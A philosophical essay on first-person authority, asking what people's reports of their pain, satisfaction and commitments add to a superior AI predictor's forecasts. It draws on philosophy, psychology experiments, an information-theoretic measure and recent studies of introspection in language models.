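# What the governed know about their own pain, satisfaction and commitments that a better predictor may not

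## Privileged access, first-person authority and the better predictor

Philosophers use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, that is, what one feels, thinks, wants or intends. Since the seventeenth century, most have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world and of other people's minds, though they agree on little else about it. This matters politically because people who object to how they are ruled often speak as the authority on their own experience. How useful their statements are to a ruler depends on what the ruler could have found out without asking. A ruler that predicts people's behaviour better than they do, as a superintelligent AI might, could find out a great deal without asking.

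Suppose an AI administration gives a resident a new work schedule, and she objects. She says that her back hurts, that she is less satisfied than she was last year, that the schedule is the cause, and that she will not give up her day of worship. The administration has a predictor, a model of her that has forecast her behaviour more accurately than she has. It forecasts that she will comply within three months and rate her life 7 out of 10.

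Most of her objection and the forecast could both be true. People go to work with sore backs, and a 7 is a drop for someone who would have said 8 a year ago. The two plainly conflict only over the day of worship. So the predictor's better record does not settle whether to believe her, and it matters what sort of authority she is claiming.

### Three claims that run together

*There's Something About Authority* (Doyle 2021) separates three things she might mean by saying that she knows best. Her beliefs about her own mind may be more secure, meaning more likely to count as knowledge, than her beliefs about other minds. She may reach them by a method that nobody else can use on her. Or her statements about herself may carry an authority that her statements about other people lack. Philosophers usually describe this authority as a presumption that what she says is true, though they dispute how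 to word it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses "privileged access" to cover both security and the special method. The presumption of truth is called "first-person authority".

In Doyle's account, security is a property of beliefs, the special method is a property of a person's cognitive capacities, and authority is a property of speech. Any of them can hold while the others fail. Introspection, or finding out about one's own current states by looking within, might be a method that only the person concerned can use and still be unreliable. Security can also exist without a special method. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle and, much later, Peter Carruthers held that people read their own minds with the same mechanisms they use on others. Someone could accept that, add that the mechanisms work somewhat better on one's own mind, and still think they go wrong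 too often for hearers to presume the results true.

First-person authority can exist without any self-knowledge. On a view that philosophers often credit to Wittgenstein, it comes from the rules of conversation. Someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has ordinarily misunderstood how such talk works, however good or bad the speaker is at self-observation. But this doesn't explain why a community would keep such a rule if speakers had no special knowledge of themselves. The 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records Crispin Wright's complaint that the view merely invites us to take as basic something we have failed to explain. An administration with a good predictor could make the same complaint. It could add that if the custom of taking people at their word grew up because nobody else had better evidence, the predictor now provides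 that evidence.

A better predictor affects each of the three claims differently. Security is a comparison, so a new competitor can change the result. Doyle's version compares a person's knowledge of her own mind with her knowledge of other minds. It could stay true without helping the resident, since she may know herself better than she knows her neighbours while the predictor is more accurate about both. She needs the comparison in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, where privileged access means that a person is better placed than anyone else to learn about her own mental states. The special method is safer, because no amount of modelling becomes her own introspection, but if introspection is unreliable, keeping the method helps her little. The presumption of truth is a rule about how hearers should treat a statement. More data may defeat it in a particular case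 without showing that the rule was a mistake.

"Authority" also has everyday senses, and Doyle lists some. A parent has authority on a son's life story from knowing it, over the length of his hair from cutting it, and over his bedtime from having the right to set it. The administration has the third kind of authority over the schedule. When the resident says that her back hurts, she has the first kind, because she speaks from knowledge. Her refusal to give up the day of worship seems closer to the second, because she is settling something as well as reporting it. Agentialists have built a theory on this idea, tracing our authority over our attitudes to our making up our own minds.

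### Infallible, incorrigible, self-intimating

Philosophers have used the terms for the strongest versions of privileged access loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Distinguishing them matters because a predictor threatens some of these versions more than others.

A person is *infallible* about a kind of mental state if she cannot falsely believe that she is in it. Pain looks like the best candidate. The philosopher Paul Churchland challenged its infallibility with a thought experiment in which torturers briefly press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times, then secretly switch to an ice cube. Churchland expects the spy to react much as before and to think, mistakenly, that he is feeling pain. A defender of infallibility can reply that the spy really does hurt for an instant because he expects to. Still, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists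 now reject infallibility almost without exception.

A self-report is *incorrigible* if nobody else could ever have sufficient grounds to correct it. Such a report can still be false. Suppose a man says he is picturing a blue jay, but he has been careless and the bird he is picturing has the wrong markings. If no evidence of this could ever reach anyone else, his report is both false and incorrigible. Because incorrigibility depends on what evidence other people could have, it is the strong claim most exposed to progress in prediction. The resident's report is not incorrigible just because her neighbours have no grounds to correct it, since someone might build an instrument that provides them.

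A state is *self-intimating* if a person cannot be in it without knowing that she is. The usual counterexample to the claim that mental states are self-intimating is David Armstrong's truck driver, who "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving and realises that he has had no awareness of what he was doing. He was evidently seeing the road without noticing that he saw it. An administration that treats silence as contentment assumes that discontent is self-intimating, and also that discontented people would speak up.

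A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against both infallibility and self-intimation. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is wrong, but she trusts him and believes it. She now has a false belief about her own attitude and no longer recognizes her actual one. Defenders of infallibility answer that Kate's belief rests on testimony, and they limit their claim to beliefs formed by introspection. That restriction is fair, but if the administration tells the resident that she is content and she eventually agrees, her agreement is still not an independent check on the forecast.

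### Descartes's certainty and Ryle's denial

René Descartes gave the strong view its classic form in the *Meditations* of 1641. He imagined a demon able to deceive him about the entire external world. Even then, he argued, he could not be wrong that he seemed to see, hear and feel warmth, though he might not really be doing so: "This cannot be false." Nor could the demon make him believe falsely that he was thinking, because being deceived requires thinking. If Descartes is right, even a being that controlled the resident's thoughts could not mislead her about how things seem to her, so a machine that only predicts what she will do could not know this better than she does.

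The guarantee is narrower than this suggests. Three years later Descartes wrote that we perceive our sensations, emotions and appetites clearly only if we take great care to judge no more than the perception strictly contains, and he called this "a very difficult rule to observe, at least with regard to sensations". By that standard "it hurts" may be safe, but "my back hurts" assumes a body, which the demon might have invented, and "I am less satisfied than last year" relies on memory.

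Some critics think he still guaranteed too much. They argue, in a line that also goes back to Wittgenstein, that you can be right only where you could be wrong, so applying the concept of pain to yourself must be something that could in principle go badly. The most widely held view today is that self-knowledge is not certain but is more secure than other empirical knowledge. Some of its defenders argue that errors in perception enter through the causal gap between a thing and our perception of it, and that there is no such gap between a sensation and our awareness of it. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that self-knowledge is even this secure. He points out that people generally take their field of vision to be sharp almost to the borders, though attending to anything away from the centre shows that little of it is clear.

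Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, rejected what he called the official theory, on which each person has private access to her own mind through constant consciousness of its events and occasional deliberate introspection. He argued that if people were automatically aware of their mental events, nobody could deceive himself about his motives or deny in good faith that he was irritated, yet people often do both. If every mental event came with awareness of it, that awareness would also need its own awareness, and so on without end. Introspection would require attending to two things at once, and it could not reach panic or fury at all, since nobody in such a state is calm enough to study it. Ryle thought people instead look back on their mental states a moment later, relying on memory, which can be careless or biased.

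He was equally skeptical about people's knowledge of their own sensations. Someone who pays close attention to a bodily feeling can be mistaken about its cause or location, and a hypochondriac can be mistaken about whether it is real. A walker absorbed in an argument may not notice his blistered heel.

Ryle replaced the two channels with an account that, three-quarters of a century later, reads like a specification for the predictor. A teacher discovers a pupil's laziness, ambition or wit from his work, his excuses, his conversation and how he compares with other pupils. The method is much the same when the teacher is himself the pupil. He then hears more of the conversation, including what he never says aloud, and is always present for the excuses. But he is worse at comparing himself with others, because he is both examiner and examinee. For Ryle, the differences between knowing oneself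 and knowing another are differences of degree, and "not all in favour of self-knowledge".

On Ryle's account, the resident's advantage is mostly that she has been present at more of her own life than anyone else. A system that records most of what she does comes close to matching that advantage, and it can also compare her with thousands of other people. Ryle's theory, if true, would therefore greatly strengthen the administration's claim to know her.

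But silent speech does not fit this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that Ryle allowed for twinges, thrills, tickles and silent soliloquies, which people know of in their own case and which do not seem detectable from outward behaviour. He never explained how people know of them. Later writers who hold that we know ourselves much as we know others make similar exceptions, also without explanation. The entry concludes that complete parity between self-knowledge and knowledge of others is probably impossible to sustain. That seems right. A good observer may well know a person's character, motives and habits as well as that person does, or better, but a twinge in the back is among the exceptions Ryle himself allowed.

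### Mill's ordinary person and Dewey's shoe

Mill (1859) used self-knowledge in a political argument long before anyone had a predictor. In the chapter of *On Liberty* on the limits of society's authority, he claimed that "the most ordinary man or woman" has immeasurably greater means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has. He argued that when society overrules such a person for their own good, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be entirely wrong, and even when they are right, people who see the case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them.

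Mill expects people to make mistakes about their own good, but argues that letting others constrain them is a far greater evil. His argument relies on a factual comparison between what an ordinary person knows of her own feelings and circumstances and what outsiders in his day could know of them, and that comparison can go out of date. A model that has learned from years of one resident's life does not judge her by a presumption as general as a Victorian magistrate's idea of what is good for working people. A well-equipped administration could also hold more detail than she does about her circumstances, since her hours, her journey to work and what she carries there are public facts. Her feelings are harder for outsiders to know, but Mill gives no separate argument that she knows them better.

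Mill also gives reasons that better prediction doesn't weaken. He argues that a person is the one most interested in her own well-being, and that other people's interest in it is trifling unless they are strongly attached to her. Someone who can predict what hurts her may still not care. But Mill's rule protects adults only in conduct that affects only themselves, and the resident's work schedule also affects whoever has to cover the shift. He writes that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. The resident can therefore use Mill's claim about what she knows, but not his full conclusion that she is the final judge.

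Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) argues against the proposal that experts should govern because the public is ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Walter Lippmann. Dewey says that the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. This divides the work more finely than Mill does. The resident could be right about her back and the administration right about the remedy, which might be a different chair rather than a change of hours.

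Dewey argues that experts whom nobody corrects become a class apart and lose touch with the needs they exist to serve, so that the wise, as he puts it, cease to be wise. Voting and majority rule are valuable largely because they force consultation beforehand, which uncovers troubles that nobody had clearly stated. Some of what the governed know therefore becomes clear only when somebody asks them and they have to argue it out. A predictor that collects data on everyone is less cut off than Dewey's experts were, but it could still become cut off from people's needs if the administration trusted its forecasts enough to stop asking people about them.

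### Does better modelling use the information up?

If the shoemaker fits the sole with pressure sensors, he may find the tight spot before the wearer says anything. Does he also know that the shoe pinches?

Many people expect algorithms to know us better than we know ourselves. Razinsky (2023) collects examples in *Better than they know themselves?*, including the AI futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that Google will know you better than your intimate partner does, and perhaps better than you do, and a similar warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Razinsky disagrees because he thinks self-understanding differs in kind from anything an algorithm produces. On his account, people live through their experiences as things that happen to them and that they care about, and even their failures to understand themselves are part of who they are. He concedes, though, that algorithmic knowledge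 can be vast and can outperform people's knowledge of themselves. His argument therefore gives the resident less than she needs, because even if her acquaintance with her own pain is unlike anything in the predictor, her saying "my back hurts" may tell the administration nothing new.

She needs her report to carry *added information*, something about her state beyond what the predictor's data already show. One answer is that it does. On this view, however well the predictor forecasts her conduct, an administration that ignores her will misjudge her condition more often than one that listens. Mill and Dewey hold this view, and so does Ryle, at least for twinges.

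The rival answer is that her word adds less as the predictor's model of her improves, until it adds nothing. Her word was useful to neighbours and magistrates because they had so little else to go on. A system that already has records of her movements, her sleep and years of her earlier remarks learns nothing new from it, and may even have predicted the sentence. Ryle's account of how we learn about character points towards this answer.

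A good record of predicting behaviour does not by itself decide between the two, because the administration could foresee every word of the complaint and still not know whether her back hurts. The answer may also differ for different parts of what she said, since her report of pain might add a good deal even if her theory about its cause adds nothing.

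## Separating feelings from causes, forecasts and commitments in an objection

The resident sounded equally sure of every part of her complaint. The administration has to separate those parts before it can decide how much to believe. "My back hurts" reports a present feeling. "The schedule is the cause" is a claim about what produced the feeling. If an official asks her to wait a few months and she answers that she will be just as miserable in the spring, she is forecasting how she will feel. "I will not give up my day of worship" states a *commitment*, a value or intention that she holds by deciding on it and standing by it.

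When the resident says she is less satisfied than last year, her memory of last year is less reliable than her report of how she feels now. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. People whose opinions nobody had manipulated remembered them accurately. So if the administration kept the resident's answers from last year, it should consult them before relying on her comparison.

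Sensations are a special case because, according to many philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no difference between how a pain seems and how it is. That argument doesn't cover causes. If she says the schedule made her back hurt, she means it would have hurt less without the schedule, and she can't feel that difference because she hasn't lived through the same months on her old hours. The argument doesn't cover forecasts either, because next spring's misery doesn't exist yet for her to observe.

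Commitments are different again, since on the agentialist view she knows hers by making up her mind. Pluralists about self-knowledge conclude that people know different kinds of mental states in different ways. If they are right, it would be odd for her authority to be equally strong on every part of her complaint.

### Explanations that an outsider could supply

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked about it directly.

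People can be wrong about stockings without being wrong about much else, so Nisbett and Wilson's claim about where such explanations come from matters more for the administration. That claim rests largely on an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how far each detail had influenced each judgment. A separate group, who never saw the file, estimated how each kind of detail would influence each kind of judgment.

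| Judgment of the applicant | Agreement between readers and observers | Readers' accuracy about the real influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, at 0.98. On the other three judgments, the readers' accounts were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, and the observers did equally badly.

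Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own reactions mostly apply a theory about what would plausibly cause such a reaction. The theory usually comes from their culture, so anyone else from that culture could apply it too. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. The only private information he uses, they suggest, is a quick check that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct explanation as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is close to asking whether the explanation adds information.

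Two of their other cases are closer to the resident's. In one, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. In the other, insomniacs blamed their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or smoking just before bed. A newly imposed schedule is a conspicuous and plausible cause of a sore back, while a badly adjusted chair is easy to miss. The resident would probably blame the schedule whichever was responsible, and so would her neighbours. The administration can therefore learn little about the actual cause from the fact that she blames the schedule.

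The evidence has weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admit several of them. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments also don't rule out that people could do better if interrupted mid-decision and told to pay attention. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data argued that it contained clear evidence of the access Nisbett and Bellows had failed to find.

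The stocking study may also have asked people about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, conclude that it fails at least one of their criteria for a proper test of awareness. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection could be expected to reach. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers may have held off choosing the early pairs out of a habit of looking around first. If so, a shopper who said "I went along the row, and the last pair seemed as good as any" would have described her decision correctly, but she wouldn't have known that deciding this way favours the right-hand end.

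In a 2002 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson concedes that people have privileged access to the causes of a response when the conscious self produced it, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases." This concession supports the resident's account of why she objects, since she may have thought her reasons through, but not her account of why her back hurts, because conscious thought did not produce the ache.

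### Defending a choice one did not make

A second line of research tests whether people notice when someone replaces their choice with a different one. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed back the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand back the other one. People usually failed to notice and explained a choice they had not made, a result the researchers named *choice blindness*.

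*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which reports a later repeat of the experiment, gives the original results. Each of the 120 participants chose between two faces 15 times and explained six of the choices, three of which had been swapped. They noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, or 26 per cent including cases where they said afterwards that something had been wrong. People who catch one swap start to look for others, so the experimenters also calculated the rate without the trials that followed a first detection, and it fell to about 20 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still missed most of them.

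In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared how people explained their real choices and swapped ones, and found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they sounded. This is the most troubling result for anyone who has to listen to complaints, because an official could not have told from the resident's fluency or conviction whether her explanation was like those people gave for swapped choices. The team presented the work as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research, which nobody was continuing at the time.

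The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not just faces. In Hall (2010), people tasted jams and smelled teas, and they noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on trust in the experimenter, since Vogel, in a Lund University thesis, found that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it.

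In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg applied the method to moral opinions, which bear more directly on commitments. They asked 160 people to mark on paper how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, such as that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper and exposed new wording for two of the statements, so that their marks now meant the opposite of what they had intended. The experimenters then asked them to read some statements aloud and discuss their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the view they had rejected minutes before.

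People can still know what they feel, despite these results. Someone who holds the swapped photograph and says she likes the smile may well like it, even though a failure of memory or attention kept her from noticing that she had picked a different face. She may also have changed her mind when she saw the photograph again, in which case she is right about her present preference and wrong only in thinking she had it all along. But the results are a reason not to treat a person's agreement with a record of her earlier views as confirmation of the record. If the administration reads the resident's complaint back to her with an error in it, she may sincerely defend the error.

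### What better questions recover

Petitmengin and her colleagues suspected that "why did you choose it?" was a bad question because it invites people to justify themselves. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students, but interviewed each student at length about one of the swapped choices before the student saw the photograph again. The interviewer asked the student to recall the moment of choosing and describe what happened first, what happened next, and how they had examined each face. The interviewer never asked why or suggested an answer.

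After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 swaps. Without the interviews, they detected 16 of 48, about the same rate as in the original study. These totals include some students who picked out the swapped photograph only after hearing about the trick. If we count only the immediate detections and the clearest later ones, the gap is wider, at 17 of 25 against 9 of 48.

The study is small, and the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and her colleagues defend this by saying that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but a transcript doesn't record tone of voice. A student who detects a swap remembers which face she chose, but her account of how she chose it may still be false. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that an administration that collects objections on a form headed "Reason for complaint" will get poor evidence and may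 wrongly blame the people who filled it in. Getting better evidence through interviews would take time, since each one in the study lasted between 17 and 45 minutes.

The strongest reply to Nisbett and Wilson is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to find the weights that best explained them, and compared these with the reports. They allowed for people who take short cuts, such as looking at a single attribute, which earlier studies had not done.

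The reported and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had an easy task, because they relied on one attribute and only had to name it, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Before publishing, the researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, who expected an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

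Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each of a new group of observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them to estimate that participant's weights accurately. The original participants did better, though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and their reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights. Observers who resembled their participant demographically did no better than others, so a shared background is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers think the participants were probably introspecting.

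This is good evidence that people know more about their deliberate choices than another person could work out by watching. It is less useful for comparing people with a predictor, because the researchers treated weights that a model had extracted from the choices as the correct answers and scored the reports against them. The experiment therefore can't show that a person knows anything about her weights that a good enough model of her choices would miss. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and could see a list of the attributes. The resident had neither advantage when she came to dislike her schedule.

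People also varied a great deal, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained why. People's own ratings of their self-insight did not predict how much they had, so the administration could not identify the reliable objectors by asking them. The result also may not extend to every kind of choice. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that the factor people named as most important matched the one inferred from their choices for only 12.9 per cent of 471 people. Random guessing among the nine factors would give about 11 per cent. But he inferred each person's top factor from only 27 choices, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the inference.

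### Forecasts of feeling

People seem to predict their feelings using the same sort of theories they use to explain them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Most of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and those who had not read it predicted that it would have. But the groups' ratings of the impact differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

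Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. Wilson later studied it with Daniel Gilbert, and they argued that people tend to overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. They named this the *impact bias* and gave two main reasons for it. People focus on the event they are imagining and forget the other things that will fill their days. They also underestimate how well they will come to terms with the event by finding excuses, consolations or something better to do.

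*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) tested this on academics coming up for tenure, a permanent post that a university grants or refuses after some years. Junior academics predicted how happy they would be in the first few years after the decision, on a scale of 1 to 7. They expected about 5.9 if they got tenure and about 3.4 if they did not, a difference of about two and a half points. Academics who had been through the decision within the past five years reported about 5.2 and 4.7, a difference of about half a point. The two groups were different people, so the study did not compare anyone's forecast with that person's own later happiness.

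Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the error in people's forecasts of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the question. People who have just read about an event take "how will you feel?" to mean how they will feel about that event. Later the researchers ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. In studies of an election result and an exam grade, Levine's team found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event quite accurately, and overestimated mainly when the second question did not mention it. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that their critics had overlooked a large body of contrary research and used faulty procedures. The two sides did not settle how large the error is. But Levine's challenge was mainly about how strongly people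 will feel, so it gives less reason to trust their predictions of how long the feeling will last.

The dispute bears on the resident's case because she and the predictor may be forecasting different things. She says that she will be just as miserable in the spring, probably meaning about the schedule. The predictor forecasts that she will rate her life 7 out of 10. If Levine and her colleagues are right, the resident could be correct that the schedule will still upset her whenever she thinks about it, and the predictor could be correct that she will not think about it most of the time. The administration should ask her whether she means the schedule or her life as a whole before it counts her forecast as wrong.

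### How far her authority reaches

Of the claims in her objection, first-person authority most strongly supports her report that her back hurts. Even Nisbett and Wilson write that a person knows what her current sensations are, and choice blindness concerns what people remember choosing, not what they feel. One experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss may count against reports of pain. People who had only a flimsy reason to accept a second round of electric shocks showed weaker skin responses and learned faster than people with a good reason, as if the shocks hurt them less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson take this as a failure to report a change in how painful the shocks seemed. But the shocks may have hurt just as much while the body reacted less. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, so it doesn't give us enough reason to rank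 her report of pain below her other claims.

Her commitment to the day of worship comes next. Nobody else can make up her mind for her, and Nisbett and Wilson include plans among the things people know more about than observers do. The moral survey is a reason for caution, since people can mistake the opposite view for their own. But ticking a box about government surveillance commits a person to very little, and someone who has kept a day of worship for years is unlikely to overlook a reversal of it. Her commitment ranks below the pain because "I will not give it up" is also a prediction of what she will do. She is an authority on what she has decided, but much less of one on whether she will hold out for three months, which is where the predictor disagrees with her.

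Her forecast that she will still be miserable is much weaker. She knows what she feels now and how she has reacted to such things before, and she may know of some peculiarity that others would miss. A predictor with her history may have most of this information too, along with data on how other people felt a few months after a similar change. She is likely to underestimate how much she will adjust, though the size of that error is still in dispute.

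Her claim that the schedule caused her bad back gets the least support. She can say when the pain began and what she was doing, which is useful evidence, but a colleague at the next desk could supply much of it. Beyond that, she relies on the same theory anyone would apply to a tired worker with a new timetable. The administration can test that theory by changing her chair or her hours and seeing whether the pain goes away. If she had said why she objects to the schedule, and had thought about it beforehand, the work of Morris and his colleagues would support that explanation much more strongly than her forecast.

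## Measuring what a self-report adds to a forecast

Before the resident says anything, the predictor already gives some probability that the schedule is harming her. Her report is useful to the administration only so far as it improves on that figure. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, has a standard measure for this. Let X be the state in question, here whether the schedule is injuring her back. Let R be her report and D the predictor's data. The added information is

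I(X;R|D) = H(X|D) − H(X|D,R)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty before the result is known and none after. The first term is the uncertainty about her back given the data, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the administration has also heard from her. The formula compares the predictor with and without her report, not the predictor's accuracy with hers.

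### How a less accurate source can help

Suppose the data give a 0.10 probability that the schedule is injuring the resident. Among people with data like hers, 70 per cent of the injured and 20 per cent of the uninjured would report an injury. Out of 1,000 such people, 100 are injured, and 70 of them report it. The other 900 are uninjured, but 180 of them also report an injury. So 70 of the 250 reports are correct, and a report from the resident raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.28. If she reports nothing, it falls to 0.04.

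She is a worse judge than the predictor here, since reports are correct for 790 of the thousand people, while forecasting "uninjured" for everyone would be correct for 900. But if she reports an injury, the probability that she is injured nearly triples. On average, her report removes about 0.07 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty left by the data.

Whether her report should change what the administration does depends on the remedies available and what they cost. If checking her chair costs a fifth as much as the injury it would prevent, the check is worth making once the probability of injury passes 0.20, and her report raises it to 0.28. If the only remedy costs half as much as the injury, the probability would have to pass 0.50, so the administration would do the same thing with or without her report.

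The 70 and 20 per cent must be rates among people with the same data as hers, not among people in general. If the data included a detailed scan of her spine, injured and uninjured people with identical scans might complain equally often, and then a complaint would not improve the forecast.

### A report that someone saw coming

The same quantity can also be written the other way round, as I(X;R|D) = H(R|D) − H(R|X,D). The last term is how unpredictable her report would still be to someone who knew both the data and the true state of her back. It can't be less than zero, so

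I(X;R|D) ≤ H(R|D)

The information a person's report adds therefore cannot exceed the predictor's uncertainty about what she would say. If the predictor forecasts a yes-or-no answer with 95 per cent confidence, and its confidence is justified, the answer adds at most 0.29 bits. At 99 per cent it adds at most 0.08. This supports the view that a person's report adds less as the model of her improves, at least when the model gets better at forecasting the report itself.

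The bound is an average, though, and a rare report can add far more. Suppose that, given the data, her chance of injury is 1 per cent, and that 70 per cent of injured people like her would report an injury but only 0.3 per cent of the uninjured would. The predictor can then be 99 per cent confident that she will report nothing, and her answer adds only about 0.04 bits on average. But if she does report an injury, the probability that she is injured rises from 1 per cent to 70 per cent. An administration that stopped reading the forms because it could nearly always predict the answers would miss the few that should change its forecast.

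A predictable report may also be true. If the predictor can forecast with certainty that the resident will say her back hurts, that may be because its data already show that it does. Her report then adds no information, but the administration has just as much reason to help her.

Suppose she has kept a pain diary for a year and the predictor uses it to forecast today's entry with 99 per cent confidence. Today's entry adds almost no new information, but the earlier entries may have supplied most of the predictor's information about her pain. If the administration stopped asking her for this reason, the diary would go out of date and the forecasts would probably get worse.

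The bound also depends on how well the predictor forecasts this particular report. The administration's model could be right about her compliance and her life rating but unable to predict whether she will say this morning that her back hurts. The figures of 0.29 and 0.08 apply only to a yes-or-no answer. If she describes where it hurts, when it started and what makes it worse, her report is much harder to predict and may add much more information, although some of the uncertainty will only be about her choice of words. Unpredictability doesn't by itself make a report informative. If she answered by tossing a coin, nobody could predict her answer, and it would carry no information about her back.

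### Testing a system against an outsider with the same evidence

A report can add information without coming from privileged access. The resident may tell the administration something new only because she was in the room and its sensors were not, and a colleague in the room could have reported the same thing. To isolate privileged access, an experimenter would have to give someone else all of the resident's evidence and see whether the resident still did better. This is nearly impossible with people but feasible with language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers can train two of them on identical data.

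In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first ones. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Self-prediction had no such advantage for sycophancy, where the two scores were 74.5 and 76.5 per cent, or for properties of long answers.

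A model might win this contest without access to its own internal states. It resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so its general assumptions about how models behave may happen to fit it best. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open-source models. They measured which of two sentences each model treated as more probable, asked it which was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. They matched the probabilities of versions that differed only in their random starting point about as well. The models judged grammar well, so the result wasn't just a failure to understand the question.

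In a second paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues asked what should count as introspection. Their example is a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody used on them while they slept, and correctly says that they have a fever. That isn't introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that an AI introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was, and models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other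 models.

Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model was stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models each learned to predict both themselves and the other, and neither had any advantage in predicting itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models could control their internal activity. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence while raising a score computed from that activity, and any effects were small and inconsistent. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

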